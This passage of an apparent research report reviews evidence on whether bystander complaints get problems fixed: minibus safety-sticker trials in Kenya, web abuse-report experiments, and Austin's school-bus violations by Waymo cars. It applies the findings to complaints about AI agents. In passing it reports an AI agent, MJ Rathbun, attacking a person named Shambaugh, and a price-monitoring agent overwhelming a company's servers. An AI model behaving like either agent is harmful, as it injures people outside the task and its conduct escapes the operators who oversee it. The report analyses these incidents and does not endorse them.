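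When *c* is larger than both δ and Δ − δ, neither passenger will speak, although both would be better off if they both did. When *c* lies between δ and Δ − δ, each will speak only if the other does, so they may both speak or both stay silent. When *c* is smaller than both, each will speak regardless. A sticker might make speaking up less embarrassing, which lowers *c*, or it might convince each passenger that the others will join in. Bystanders who could report an AI agent face much the same problem, since each person who reports takes on the trouble of doing so and everyone shares the benefit.

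The first trial recruited 2,276 long-distance minibuses and put stickers in just over half of them, chosen at random. To keep drivers from removing the stickers, the researchers held a weekly lottery. A winning driver received up to 5,000 shillings, about a week's wages, if an inspector found all the stickers in place. Four insurance companies, which did not know about the experiment at the time, supplied the accident claims. Habyarimana and Jack found that the stickers cut claims by half to two-thirds, from an annual rate of about 10%. Claims involving injury or death fell by at least half. In a survey eight months into the trial, drivers with stickers reported more complaints from passengers than other drivers.

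This is much stronger evidence than the insurers' truck figures, because the stickers were assigned at random rather than in response to a bad year. But the trial was too small to measure a moderate effect reliably. Brown (2018), in *Zusha! Additional Calculations*, estimated that if the stickers cut accidents by 20%, a trial of this size would have had only a 24% chance of finding a statistically significant effect. On his assumptions, the estimated drop had to be at least about a third to be significant, so if the true effect was 20%, any significant drop would have been an overestimate.

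The researchers ran a second trial, partly to check that the first result wasn't a fluke. It lasted from 2011 to 2013 and, according to J-PAL's *Encouraging Behavioral Change to Improve Road Safety in Kenya*, included 11,737 minibuses. About 7,900 received one of four kinds of sticker, with text alone or with pictures of angry passengers, injuries or wrecked vehicles. Another 1,759 received placebo stickers that only wished passengers a good journey, and 2,093 received no sticker.

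Vehicles with real stickers had 25% fewer claims than expected, a drop of 1.7 percentage points from an annual rate of 6.86%. The researchers estimated that this prevented about 140 accidents and saved 55 lives a year. Stickers that urged passengers to act together reduced claims by 32%, which fits the idea that people are more willing to speak up when they expect support. Stickers showing wrecked vehicles reduced them by 34%, but the researchers did not test whether the differences between the kinds of sticker could be due to chance.

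### Doubts about the Kenyan results

The charity evaluator GiveWell considered recommending the sticker campaign, Zusha! ("protest" in Swahili), to its donors. GiveWell's *Georgetown University Initiative on Innovation, Development, and Evaluation* (2018) calls the evidence from the two trials "reasonably strong" but assumes the real effect is much smaller than either trial found.

GiveWell's most technical objection is that, by chance or otherwise, the minibuses that would receive stickers in the second trial already had significantly more accidents than the others before it began. The researchers measured the change in each group's accident rate and subtracted one from the other. This works if the sticker group was always more dangerous, because a constant difference cancels out. But suppose both groups normally have an accident rate of 8%, and the sticker group has 9% in the year before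 the trial through bad luck. When its rate returns to 8%, the calculation shows a drop of one percentage point, even if the stickers did nothing. This is regression to the mean, which may also have made the truck placards look more effective than they were, though in that case because fleets chose when to sign up.

The researchers replied that the stickered minibuses had also had more accidents in earlier years, so a single unlucky period could not fully explain the difference. They argued that these minibuses were, if anything, becoming more dangerous over time, which would mean the trial underestimated the benefit of the stickers. GiveWell noted that the gap between the groups had widened just before the trial by roughly as much as the stickers later appeared to reduce it, as would be expected if the widening was luck. Both arguments could be partly right, because a group can be more dangerous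 than average and also have an unusually bad year.

Another error would have made the stickers look less effective than they were. Some drivers switched between minibuses with and without stickers, and nearly all passengers rode in both, so the stickers may have made the comparison group safer too. At most 28% of drivers in the comparison group had driven another vehicle, and Brown assumed that all passengers had seen the stickers elsewhere. He also assumed that both these drivers and the passengers carried over a fifth of the stickers' effect. The true effect would then be the measured effect multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.28 × 0.2) × 1/(1 − 0.2), or about 1.32, which would turn a 25% reduction into 33%. Brown admits that he had very little information to support the figure of a fifth for either group.

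GiveWell also found it hard to see how the stickers could have had such a large effect. Many drivers did not keep them up. In the second trial, between 70% and 90% of the lottery winners still had all their stickers after one month, but only about 20% did after six. The researchers said they had put less effort into tracking down winners by then, and they gave the vehicles new stickers after about six months. Average speeds fell by only about 1 km/h. Passengers in vehicles with stickers were no more likely to report complaining to the driver than those in other vehicles.

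That last result is less damaging than it looks, because a driver who slows down to avoid complaints gives his passengers less to complain about, so the number of complaints can stay the same or even fall. The first trial partly avoided this problem because its comparison included only passengers who had experienced a dangerous trip, and those whose vehicles had stickers were more likely to speak up. In the second trial, about 17% of passengers spoke to the driver, but more than half of their complaints were about breakdowns and other interruptions, and only 30% were about reckless driving.

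Placebo stickers, which had messages such as "Travel well" and did not ask anyone to complain, also had a nearly significant effect on accidents, according to GiveWell's *Why we're considering Zusha! as a potential 2017 top charity*. The lottery may explain this, because it included vehicles with placebo stickers but not those without stickers. Drivers who might have to show their minibuses to an inspector may have felt watched or taken better care of their vehicles. The placebo result could also be chance. Either way, the trials provide better evidence that the whole package of stickers, prizes and inspections reduced accidents than that passengers' complaints did.

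The effect of the first trial also wore off. After seven years, the researchers could not detect any lasting benefit, and they compared dangerous driving to a chronic condition that needs continuing treatment. They now change the stickers' design every six months in case passengers stop noticing them.

### Trials and complaint lines outside Kenya

Georgetown University, where Habyarimana and Jack work, had begun similar trials in Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda by early 2017. The Ugandan trial was the most important because Brown estimated that its sample of 7,875 vehicles and high accident rate gave it a 93% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. The Tanzanian trial had only a 31% chance, and police there would not let the researchers see accident records directly. In its 2018 review, GiveWell considered preliminary results from Uganda and Tanzania when it lowered its estimate for Kenya, but gave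 no figures for them.

The Life You Can Save's *Our Decision to No Longer Feature Zusha! On Our Best Charities List* mentions "valuable insight" from Uganda and Tanzania but again gives no results. It cites only the two Kenyan trials as evidence that the stickers prevent accidents. A charity recommender would probably have mentioned a clear success in Uganda, but this is only a guess about what the trial found. The Life You Can Save withdrew its recommendation because it lacked enough information about the campaign's future plans. Georgetown started another trial in Nigeria in November 2022 with a bus company that has nearly 3,000 vehicles, and planned to track their accidents for a year.

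Some passengers and drivers in Uganda were sceptical. Segawa's *Stickers Urge Ugandan Passengers to Call out Reckless Drivers* quotes the manager of a bus company that had displayed the stickers for two years and had also given passengers numbers to call. He said that few passengers used the numbers and that people ignored the stickers. One taxi driver said that passengers only spoke to him to demand that he go faster. Another, with thirty years of experience, said that people did complain about speeding and that he slowed down when they did. The demands to go faster show that public feedback can encourage the behaviour a programme is meant to prevent.

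Zambia tried a system much closer to the American truck placards. In 2016, its Road Transport and Safety Agency introduced stickers with a free phone number that bus passengers could use to report reckless driving. An agency worker would phone the bus's owner, who would phone the driver. According to *Impact of passenger engagement through road safety bus stickers* (Phiri, Prescott and colleagues, 2018), the agency lost confidence in this system because the driver might never hear about the complaint if the owner did not answer. Even if everyone answered, the passengers remained in danger during the calls. The agency designed new stickers that told passengers to speak to the driver themselves, and Phiri and colleagues planned to test them on 2,110 minibuses and 300 large buses. They expected that the phone number did nothing to prevent reckless driving, but they had not measured this.

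The Zambian example shows that the Kenyan trials were far from a test of bystander reporting. A passenger can see what the driver is doing and demand an immediate change, but a pedestrian can't, and neither can someone who receives a message from an AI agent at night and has to find its operator in the morning. The Kenyan stickers also bypassed the operator, so a different experiment is more useful for finding out what happens when information reaches the person in charge.

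### What minibus owners did with safety data

Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring Technologies on Contracts and Employee Behavior*, fitted tracking devices to 255 minibuses in Nairobi. They randomly chose 125 owners to receive the data through an app. The app showed where the vehicle was, how far it had gone and how long the engine had been running. A separate tab showed speeding, sudden braking, sharp turns and hard acceleration. Nobody told the drivers whether their minibus's owner could see the data.

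Owners normally had to take a driver's word for the day's takings, but now they could check. By the last month of the study, repair costs had fallen by 46%, apparently because drivers took fewer shortcuts along rough roads. Drivers worked 1.4 hours more per day and hid less of their revenue, and profits rose by 13%. Owners also had safety data but generally did not use it to make driving safer. Speeding stayed the same, and other kinds of dangerous driving did not change significantly.

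This is probably because bad driving harms the vehicle's owner less than it harms everyone else. A driver who speeds through a crowd may endanger many people without damaging the vehicle, and insurance covers part of the cost of an accident. When the researchers paid drivers small sums for driving safely, violations fell, but the improvement disappeared after the payments stopped.

*Monitoring in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2024), the study's later version, reports that owners changed their contracts to get more effort and less risk-taking from drivers. The earlier results suggest that this change was mostly about risk to the vehicle. In a survey six months after the study, 65% of drivers said that the device had made their job easier. According to UC Santa Cruz (2024), where Schönholzer works, drivers who behaved well had often found it hard to convince suspicious owners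 that they did, and they could use the data as evidence.

This trial casts serious doubt on the idea that a complaint line works simply by informing the operator. The Nairobi owners received more accurate and more frequent information than any bystander could provide, and they could replace the driver at will. They acted on the information that affected their own profits. Complaints might have influenced them more than numbers in an app, since an angry caller can go to the police or the newspapers. American trucking companies can also face large lawsuits after a crash, which may be why placards appealed to them and their insurers. But an operator who isn't harmed by a problem may well do nothing about it.

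### Patient complaints about doctors

Hospitals have collected complaints about individual professionals for longer. Sometimes patients confront doctors directly, as Kenyan passengers did with drivers. Habyarimana and Jack cite studies by McGuckin and colleagues in which encouraging patients to ask doctors whether they had washed their hands improved the doctors' behaviour. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee developed a programme that relies instead on complaints sent to the hospital.

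Patients and their families complain to the hospital without being asked. Trained staff sort the complaints by subject and give each doctor a risk score based on how many complaints the doctor has received compared with others. A specially trained colleague, called a "peer messenger", then visits doctors with high scores. The messenger shows each doctor the complaints and how the doctor compares with peers, but does not investigate individual incidents or prescribe a remedy. If the complaints continue, the hospital's leaders can step in with a formal plan and, eventually, discipline.

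*An Intervention Model That Promotes Accountability* (Pichert et al., 2013) describes how 178 peer messengers visited 373 doctors with high complaint scores at 16 American medical centres between 2005 and 2009. Almost all the doctors (97%) took the visit professionally. Scores later improved by at least 15% for 64% of the doctors, stayed about the same for 19% and got worse for 17%.

The programme applies Strahilevitz's second mechanism by using complaints to find the few people who attract most of them. It also specifies who will deliver the message and what happens if the first conversation fails, which the truck placard schemes leave to each company. But the 64% figure probably exaggerates the programme's effect. The hospitals chose these doctors because they had unusually high scores, and some of those scores would have fallen anyway. Pichert and colleagues had no comparison group of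 similar doctors who were not visited. They also measured success by the number of complaints, so a doctor who became more polite but no safer would count as improved. The Kenyan trials used insurance claims, which depend much less on whether someone is pleasant.

Patients can also identify who they are complaining about more easily than most bystanders can. They know which hospital they visited and can usually find out the doctor's name, so a complaint can go into that doctor's file.

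### What carries over to AI agents

Of the two mechanisms, deterrence changes most when the complaints are about software. A truck driver with a placard may slow down for fear of losing a job, but an AI agent has no job to lose, and there is little reason to expect it to behave better because its messages carry a complaint address. The address might, however, make the operator more careful about what the agent is allowed to do and how often to check on it.

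The Nairobi trial suggests that whether complaints about AI agents work will depend on what the operator stands to lose. A company that sells an AI booking service may lose customers if its agents annoy hotels, so it has a reason to respond. MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous, had no customers and could hear about the attack on Shambaugh without losing anything, so the same complaint could easily have failed. Fines, higher insurance premiums or the loss of an account could give careless operators a reason to respond, but the cash payments in Nairobi stopped working as soon as they ended, so a single penalty may not be enough.

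Identification could work better for agents than it does for drivers. If a trucking company receives one complaint about each of its thousand drivers, it learns almost nothing about which ones are dangerous and would have to retrain each of them separately. If a thousand copies of an agent run on the same model with the same settings and each receives one complaint, the company running them has a thousand reports of what may be a single fault. One correction could fix every copy, and it would last until somebody changed the software again, whereas the Georgian drivers lost about half of their improvement in two weeks.

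This advantage is smaller when each operator sets up an agent differently. MJ Rathbun had its own personality file, so correcting that file would not have changed other people's agents. Complaints about such agents would have to identify the worst operators, as they identify the worst drivers in a fleet. Shared software can also spread a new fault as quickly as a correction. A company that changes its agents in response to complaints may stop only the behaviour that people noticed.

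Confronting the agent directly, as a matatu passenger might confront the driver, is a less promising option. An agent that reads replies may stop when somebody objects, but developers have good reasons not to let strangers give their agents orders, because attackers could do so too. An apology from an agent, like the one MJ Rathbun posted, also doesn't mean that it will undo the harm.

Companies that run many agents could find out fairly cheaply whether complaint labels help by giving a visible contact address to a random half of their agents and comparing the two groups. None of the truck insurers seem to have done this with placards. The companies would need a measure of harm other than complaints, such as how many websites block their agents or how many of the agents' posts a platform removes, because agents with an address would attract more complaints even if they behaved better. Until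 someone runs such a test, the closest evidence about software comes from people who have told the operators of websites and networks that something was wrong with their systems.

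## Whether reports to website and network operators got problems fixed

Hackers often break into ordinary websites and use them to infect visitors' computers or send people to fake shops. The owner may not notice for months. Anyone else who notices is much like a bystander harmed by an AI agent, because they have to persuade a stranger to fix something they can't fix themselves. Since 2011, researchers have run experiments in which they reported problems to some operators but not others, so this evidence is considerably better than the evidence on truck placards.

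### How an abuse report reaches the right person

People who run networks call these complaints abuse reports. A complainant can guess where to send one or look it up. A 1997 technical standard sets common mailbox names for organisations, so a message to "abuse" at a website's domain should reach somebody responsible. Public registration records, known as WHOIS, may list a contact for whoever registered the domain. Records for the website's IP address show which hosting company or internet provider is in charge of that address.

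A report to the host has to go through more steps. The host has to work out which customer was using the IP address at the time and pass the complaint on. If that customer is a reseller, the reseller has to pass it on again. The host can also ignore the report, help with the repair, suspend the server or drop the customer, as Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2026) explain in *Tickets to Hide*. Under industry guidance, hosts should deal first with child sexual abuse material, then with attacks that knock other computers offline, then with malware and phishing. Spam comes lower, and port scanning, in which software probes strangers' computers for a way in, comes near the bottom.

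When hosts and website owners act on these reports, they mostly do so voluntarily, according to the survey *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime*. The person complaining usually has no contract with them and can't make them respond. The same is true of most bystanders who complain about an AI agent.

### Reports about infected websites

In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) studied infected websites that members of the public had reported to StopBadware, an anti-malware non-profit. They randomly assigned each website to receive no report, a brief report or a detailed report on the infection. After one day, 32% of the websites in the detailed group were clean, compared with 13% of those that received no report. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%.

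It took about six detailed reports to get one extra website cleaned within 16 days, since many owners would have fixed the problem anyway. Brief reports worked about as well as sending nothing. This is discouraging because ordinary bystanders are more likely to write "your website is attacking people" than to explain where the malicious code is. A second report from a different source did not help either.

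Hosts receive far more reports than they can investigate, and industry guidance recommends that they consider who is complaining. Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, tested whether the sender's reputation affects cleanup. They obtained a private list of websites that a criminal network called Asprox had infected and that nobody had reported before. They left about half unreported and reported the rest to both the host and the website's owner. Every report gave the malicious address, the time of detection and a description of what the malware did. The reports differed only in their sender, which was an individual with a Gmail account, Delft University of Technology or StopBadware.

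Asprox changed its methods during the experiment, so Çetin and colleagues analysed the two periods separately.

| Sender of the report | Clean after 16 days, first period | Clean after 16 days, second period |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 35% | 26% |
| Individual | 70% | 49% |
| University | 65% | 44% |
| StopBadware | 81% | 48% |

Reports clearly helped in both periods, but the differences between senders were not statistically significant. This is encouraging for bystanders without impressive job titles. However, each sender had only about 20 websites in the first period and 60 in the second, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

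Reports were less effective in the second period, and Çetin and colleagues think this was because the infections had become harder to confirm. In the first period, the infected websites sent visitors a malicious file. In the second, they redirected visitors to fraudulent advertising, and anyone who opened the malicious page directly saw only an error message. An owner who checked might have concluded that the report was wrong. But the researchers did not choose which websites had which infection, so it may instead be that recipients cared less about advertising fraud than about malware.

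Some recipients act on reports without checking them. Çetin and colleagues describe an experiment by Canali and others, who rented web servers, infected them and then complained to the hosts. About half the hosts acted, usually by suspending the account. Canali's team also sent false complaints, and 3 of 22 hosts suspended an account without evidence of wrongdoing.

### Reports about websites that were only vulnerable

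Other researchers have reported weaknesses that hackers might exploit. These reports are less like a bystander's complaint, because the weaknesses may not have caused any harm yet and the recipient has less reason to hurry. But the experiments were much larger, and they tested different ways of reaching people.

After the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, Durumeric and colleagues contacted the administrators of some vulnerable systems. According to Çetin and colleagues, 39.5% of the administrators contacted fixed the problem, compared with 26.8% of those not contacted. Heartbleed had already been widely reported in the news, so most of the administrators contacted had probably heard of it.

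For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues contacted thousands of organisations about less famous problems: industrial control systems left open to the internet, misconfigured firewalls, and servers that attackers were using to flood victims with traffic. Detailed emails sent directly to the WHOIS contacts worked best. After two weeks, about three times as many recipients had fixed an industrial control system as in the comparison group, and about 2.4 times as many had fixed a firewall. But even with the best method, no more than 18% of recipients fixed anything, and many of those fixed only some of their machines.

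The emails had no measurable effect on the servers that were helping to flood victims with traffic. This is the most worrying result for bystanders, because these servers were already harming other people. Earlier campaigns had asked operators to fix the same problem, so the remaining operators had probably ignored those requests or not known how to respond. A system of voluntary reports may quickly run out of operators who are willing to help.

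Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, had similar difficulties with about 44,800 vulnerable websites. They divided the websites into five equal groups, one of which received no reports at first. For the others, they wrote to standard mailboxes such as "abuse" and "info", to the WHOIS contacts, to the hosts, or to trusted organisations such as national computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which coordinate responses to security problems. By the end, 74.5% of the websites were still vulnerable. Nearly all of them had flaws in WordPress, a popular program for building websites, that an existing update would have fixed. Writing to the WHOIS contacts worked best for these websites, but it raised the share repaired by only about 3 percentage points.

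Li and colleagues found that a second email a month later made no difference, while Stock and colleagues found that reminders persuaded more people to open the report. Li and colleagues had a better test because they chose at random who would get the second email, but their groups were small. Their long emails also did slightly better than their short ones, although the difference could have been chance. When Stock and colleagues finally wrote to their comparison group, they put all the details in the email instead of behind a link, and fewer WordPress websites were repaired as a result. The useful part of a report may therefore be the evidence that lets the recipient find the problem, and it seems too simple to conclude from Vasek and Moore that longer reports are better.

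### Reports that nobody read

Many reports failed before anyone read the evidence in them. Of the 240 emails that Çetin and colleagues sent to website owners, 173 bounced, mostly because the owner had never set up an abuse mailbox. Only one of the emails to hosts bounced. Stock and colleagues found no WHOIS entry for about 18.5% of domains. In their WHOIS group of nearly 9,000 websites, the owners of only about 550 opened the report.

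Intermediaries, such as web hosts and national response teams, were easier to reach but often did not pass reports on. In Stock and colleagues' experiment, the five largest hosts, which were responsible for about a quarter of the websites, did not react. Li and colleagues asked the American government's response team, US-CERT, to distribute some of their reports, but the organisations in that group were no more likely to fix their systems than those in the comparison group. The researchers suspected that US-CERT had not forwarded anything, and one foreign response team confirmed that it had received nothing. Germany's CERT was more helpful to Stock and colleagues, and hosts were also more willing to act on information from it. A sender's reputation may matter more to an organisation that handles reports every day than to the owner of a small website.

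Stock and colleagues tried again with more than 24,000 domains in *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018). They varied the tone and format of their emails, and followed up some that got no response with phone calls, letters and social media messages. They blamed failures on spam filters, distrust of unfamiliar senders and some owners' reluctance to repair problems they knew about. The other channels reached some people whom email had missed, but not enough to justify the extra work on a large scale. For a bystander with one complaint, a phone call may still be worth the small effort.

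Most of the websites in the newest experiment weren't fixed, even though almost no emails bounced. Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, looked for German websites that hackers had altered to send visitors from search engines to fake pharmacies, casinos and shops. Visitors who typed in the address saw the normal website, so owners rarely noticed. Between April 2022 and November 2023, the researchers had emails in German sent to 581 owners, with a reminder two weeks later if necessary. They copied the addresses by hand from each website's contact page, and only two emails bounced.

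Some emails came from a university, some from the hosting companies IONOS and GoDaddy, and some from Germany's federal CERT. A third of the emails from each sender only described the problem, a third mentioned that the host might block the website or take other action, and a third warned of damage to its reputation. Eight weeks later, 58% of the websites were still hacked. Owners who received an email fixed their websites sooner than those who did not, but neither the sender nor the warning made a significant difference. The comparison was not fully random, since each host wrote to its own customers and the researchers made sure to notify any hospitals and schools.

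Hennig and colleagues then phoned owners who had not fixed their websites and reached 210 of them. Of the 168 who declined a full interview, 75 said they had not known about the email. Of the 42 who agreed, 28 had read the email, but 11 had taken it for spam and nine had not thought the problem urgent. One said that the average person "who sells his cake on the internet" would never have heard of the CERT. Another doubted that a federal office would check an unimportant website for free. Unlike the Gmail user, official senders can seem to offer help that is too good to be true.

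Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied quarantining a vulnerable system until somebody repairs it, which is harder to overlook than an emailed warning. Hennig and colleagues cite this work as evidence that quarantine raises repair rates. They also cite a German experiment by Maaß and colleagues on websites that broke privacy rules. Its success rate ranged from 34% to 76% depending on the sender, the message and whether it came by email or post. Letters did better than emails, and messages from a university's law group that mentioned fines did better than those from computer scientists.

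### What one host did with 1.3 million reports

These experiments measured websites from the outside, so they usually could not show whether the host or its customer had ignored a report. Bijmans and colleagues had the internal records of a Dutch hosting company with a reputation for tolerating abuse, which investigators had raided in 2020. The company received about 1.3 million abuse reports over nine years, and the researchers could link only 2.6% of them to a message from the company to the customer responsible. Most reports were about copyright, but even without those the figure was below 10%.

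The company could usually have found the customer, but it had little reason to try. About 87% of the reports contained one of its IP addresses, and the researchers could match 99.7% of those to an account using the company's own records. One system that detected blog spam sent the company 30,467 automatic complaints and never got a response. The company also almost always ignored individuals who reported child sexual abuse material, although it acted on many such reports from official hotlines.

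The company paid much more attention to Spamhaus, which publishes lists of computers that send spam or take part in attacks. Other networks use these lists to block email. If a host does not deal with a listed computer, Spamhaus can extend the listing to neighbouring addresses and eventually to the host's entire network. About 60% of Spamhaus's spam reports led the company to contact a customer, compared with 19% of all spam reports. In 2011 the company told a customer, "Spamhaus listed your IPs, and we didn't care." It had changed its mind because Spamhaus later blocked all its addresses, and thousands of other customers could not send email.

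The company acted for similar reasons in other cases. It dealt quickly with outgoing attacks that slowed its own network. It responded to copyright complaints when lawyers or a Dutch anti-piracy group threatened legal action, but ignored almost all of the 126,085 complaints from one company that specialised in them. As the Dutch government put more pressure on hosts, the company contacted customers about 85% of reports of child sexual abuse material in 2020, compared with 46% over the whole period. Similarly, the Nairobi minibus owners used tracking data to protect their profits but did little about speeding.

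This was an unusually bad host, and Bijmans and colleagues warn against applying its figures to the industry. They also counted messages to customers, not repairs. But the case helps explain why Çetin and colleagues found no effect of the sender's reputation. A recipient may not care whether a stranger writes from a university or a Gmail account, but does care whether the sender can cut off its email. A bystander without that power might do better to report to an organisation that has it, as Bijmans and colleagues suggest.

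Publicity can also put pressure on hosts. Çetin and colleagues describe a study in which researchers published rankings of the networks that sent the most spam. Spam from the ranked networks fell by 15.9% relative to a group whose results the researchers did not publish. The improvement was modest, but it didn't require the networks to cooperate or anyone to find the right address for reports.

### AI crawlers and coding agents

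None of these experiments involved AI agents, so it takes some guesswork to apply them to complaints about AI crawlers, programs that collect web pages for AI companies. The most similar complaints in Bijmans and colleagues' data are probably those about port scanning. Crawlers and port scanners both send unrequested traffic to strangers' computers, and each request usually does little harm. The Dutch host contacted customers about only 3.9% of the reports, many of them automatic, in the category that included port scanning. But when one customer's servers were causing hourly complaints, the host told that customer that scanning was acceptable only if people could opt out and the customer had a page explaining the service. Website owners might reasonably ask AI crawler operators to meet the same conditions.

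Evidence should be less of a problem for these complaints. A website can log when each request arrived and from which IP address, and a host can check this against its own records. In Chocron and colleagues' example, a price-monitoring agent overwhelmed a company's servers. The company could ask the agent's host to contact the operator without learning the operator's identity, though this would be harder if the agent spread its requests over many networks. Websites could also use their logs to check whether the requests stopped. A group of websites could therefore test whether complaints work by reporting a random half of the crawlers that bothered them and comparing the two halves.

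Operators' motives are a bigger difference. The owner of a hacked website is also a victim and normally wants the malware gone, while a company that runs a crawler wants the pages it collects. More than half of the German website owners still failed to fix a problem that gave them no benefit, so polite emails are unlikely to work better on operators who profit from the behaviour.

Complaints about coding agents have some advantages over reports of hidden malware. A volunteer who complains to GitHub can link to what the agent posted, and GitHub's staff can look at it immediately and suspend the account themselves, whereas the owner of a hacked website may not know how to repair it. But the staff still have to notice a genuine complaint among many worthless ones and decide that the agent has broken a rule. Writing to the operator instead may achieve nothing, even if the message arrives. MJ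 Rathbun's operator learned of the complaints from the agent itself and left it running. That is only an anecdote, but it fits the experiments, in which many people read a report and did nothing.

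## What public complaints have changed about driverless cars and delivery robots

Complaints from strangers should be most likely to work for driverless taxis and delivery robots, which are much easier to complain about than an anonymous coding agent. People can see the machine, film it and usually read the company's name on its side. The same company generally owns the machine and controls its software, so nobody has to trace responsibility through hosts and model vendors.

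### Where a passer-by can complain

Driverless cars have licence plates. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses record cars that pass illegally, and under a city ordinance, the fine goes to the registered owner. For cars run by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, the owner is Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

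Delivery robots don't have plates, so some states require a label instead. Virginia's 2017 law required a unique number and a visible way to identify the operator. Texas and Washington passed laws in 2019 that require a marker with a name, contact details and a unique number. Like a truck placard, the marker doesn't oblige the company to answer complaints or count them.

People can also report problems through 311, the phone number and app that many American cities use for non-emergency complaints. Austin publishes a dashboard of incidents involving driverless cars, which draws on 311 reports from residents and reports from city departments. A city that licenses robots can set rules for them, and the wording affects what counts as a violation. LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021), from the Los Angeles transport department, defines a robot as "parking" only after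 it has been inactive for over an hour, so one that has blocked a pavement for twenty minutes is still "dwelling".

When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police have no driver to ticket. California addressed this in Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024. From July 2026, officers can issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law, and the company must send the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. Companies must also keep a phone line open for emergency workers. Members of the public can't issue these notices, so a pedestrian still has to persuade an officer to act.

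The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, takes complaints from anyone online or by phone. But NHTSA designed the form mainly for vehicle owners and asks for a vehicle identification number, which a pedestrian is unlikely to know. When NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses, its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) listed no complaints to its investigators and one incident from the news.

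### How Austin's schools found the violations

When a school bus flashes its lights and extends its stop arm (a folding stop sign on its side), Texas drivers must stop and wait until the bus moves off. Other states have similar laws. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta, Georgia, stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it while children were getting off.

Somebody used a phone to film a Waymo car passing a school bus, and the video went viral. Waymo said the bus had blocked the driveway the car was leaving and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October and gave "Media Reports" as the reason. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it likely that similar incidents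 had already happened.

The video also led the Austin school district to check its own records. All 519 of the district's buses have cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Its bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo's cars, an assistant chief of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The cameras had been recording violations and generating tickets since August, but apparently nobody at the district had noticed a pattern until the Atlanta case.

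By late October, Austin ISD had found 12 violations. On 29 October, the district's lawyer asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and fix the problem immediately. Waymo replied on 5 November that it had made "certain software updates". In a second letter on 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district reported 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's reply. In one, a car drove off while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused.

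### Why Waymo changed its software

Waymo gave its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the recall form it filed with NHTSA. Its cars already had a feature meant to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August and widely deployed in mid-September changed how the system predicted the movements of other road users. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was obstructing the bus and drive on.

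Waymo dated the first known case to 22 September and said its own monitoring had found it. (The Atlanta incident happened on the same date, but the two may be different cases, because Waymo described a car that slowed to 5 mph and NHTSA described one that stopped.) In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the fault and developed a fix. On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided to release the fix without waiting for the next regular update. The fix reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

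The district's first letter probably did not lead to this discovery, because it came only a day before Waymo's committee decided to release a correction. It could have made the matter more urgent. But by then the federal investigation had been open for almost two weeks, the video had been public for longer, and Waymo knew of relevant citations dating from 25 September. Any of these might have prompted the engineers' analysis, or Waymo's monitoring might have been enough on its own.

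The district's influence on the recall is easier to trace. Four days after the district's second letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to Waymo. In that letter, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) cited the district's 19 incidents and asked whether Waymo had suspended operations at the times requested, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. Waymo was already under investigation and might have done so anyway, but the district had given the regulator specific evidence to ask about.

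All 3,067 cars already had the new software at the time of the recall, but the recall forced Waymo to describe the fault publicly and state that it had corrected every car by 17 November. Anyone who recorded a violation after that date could therefore argue that the correction was inadequate.

The regulator also had much more power than the district. Austin's tickets cost $300 each, while NHTSA warned Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) that failing to answer its questions properly could cost up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA asked how many complaints Waymo had received over three years, which channel each complaint had come through, and how the company had first learned of each incident. Those answers would be better evidence of what complaints contributed than the order of events.

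Outside evidence was especially important in this case because none of the cars had hit anyone. NHTSA requires driverless-car companies to report certain crashes. When a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, the company reported it to the regulator the same day, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation based on that report. A car that passes a school bus without touching anybody may never appear in a crash report, even if the manoeuvre was dangerous.

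### Whether the violations stopped

The district's cameras kept recording after Waymo's correction.

| Date | Total violations recorded in Austin | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Late October 2025 | 12 | NewsNation |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | Austin ISD |
| Early December 2025 | 20 | FOX 7 Austin |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | School Transportation News |

The five violations that alarmed the district in November are weak evidence that the correction had failed, because the last of them took place on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished updating its cars. The five violations after 20 November are more worrying. They came at a slower rate, about 0.6 a week compared with 1.5 earlier in the school year, but the later period included school holidays and the numbers are small.

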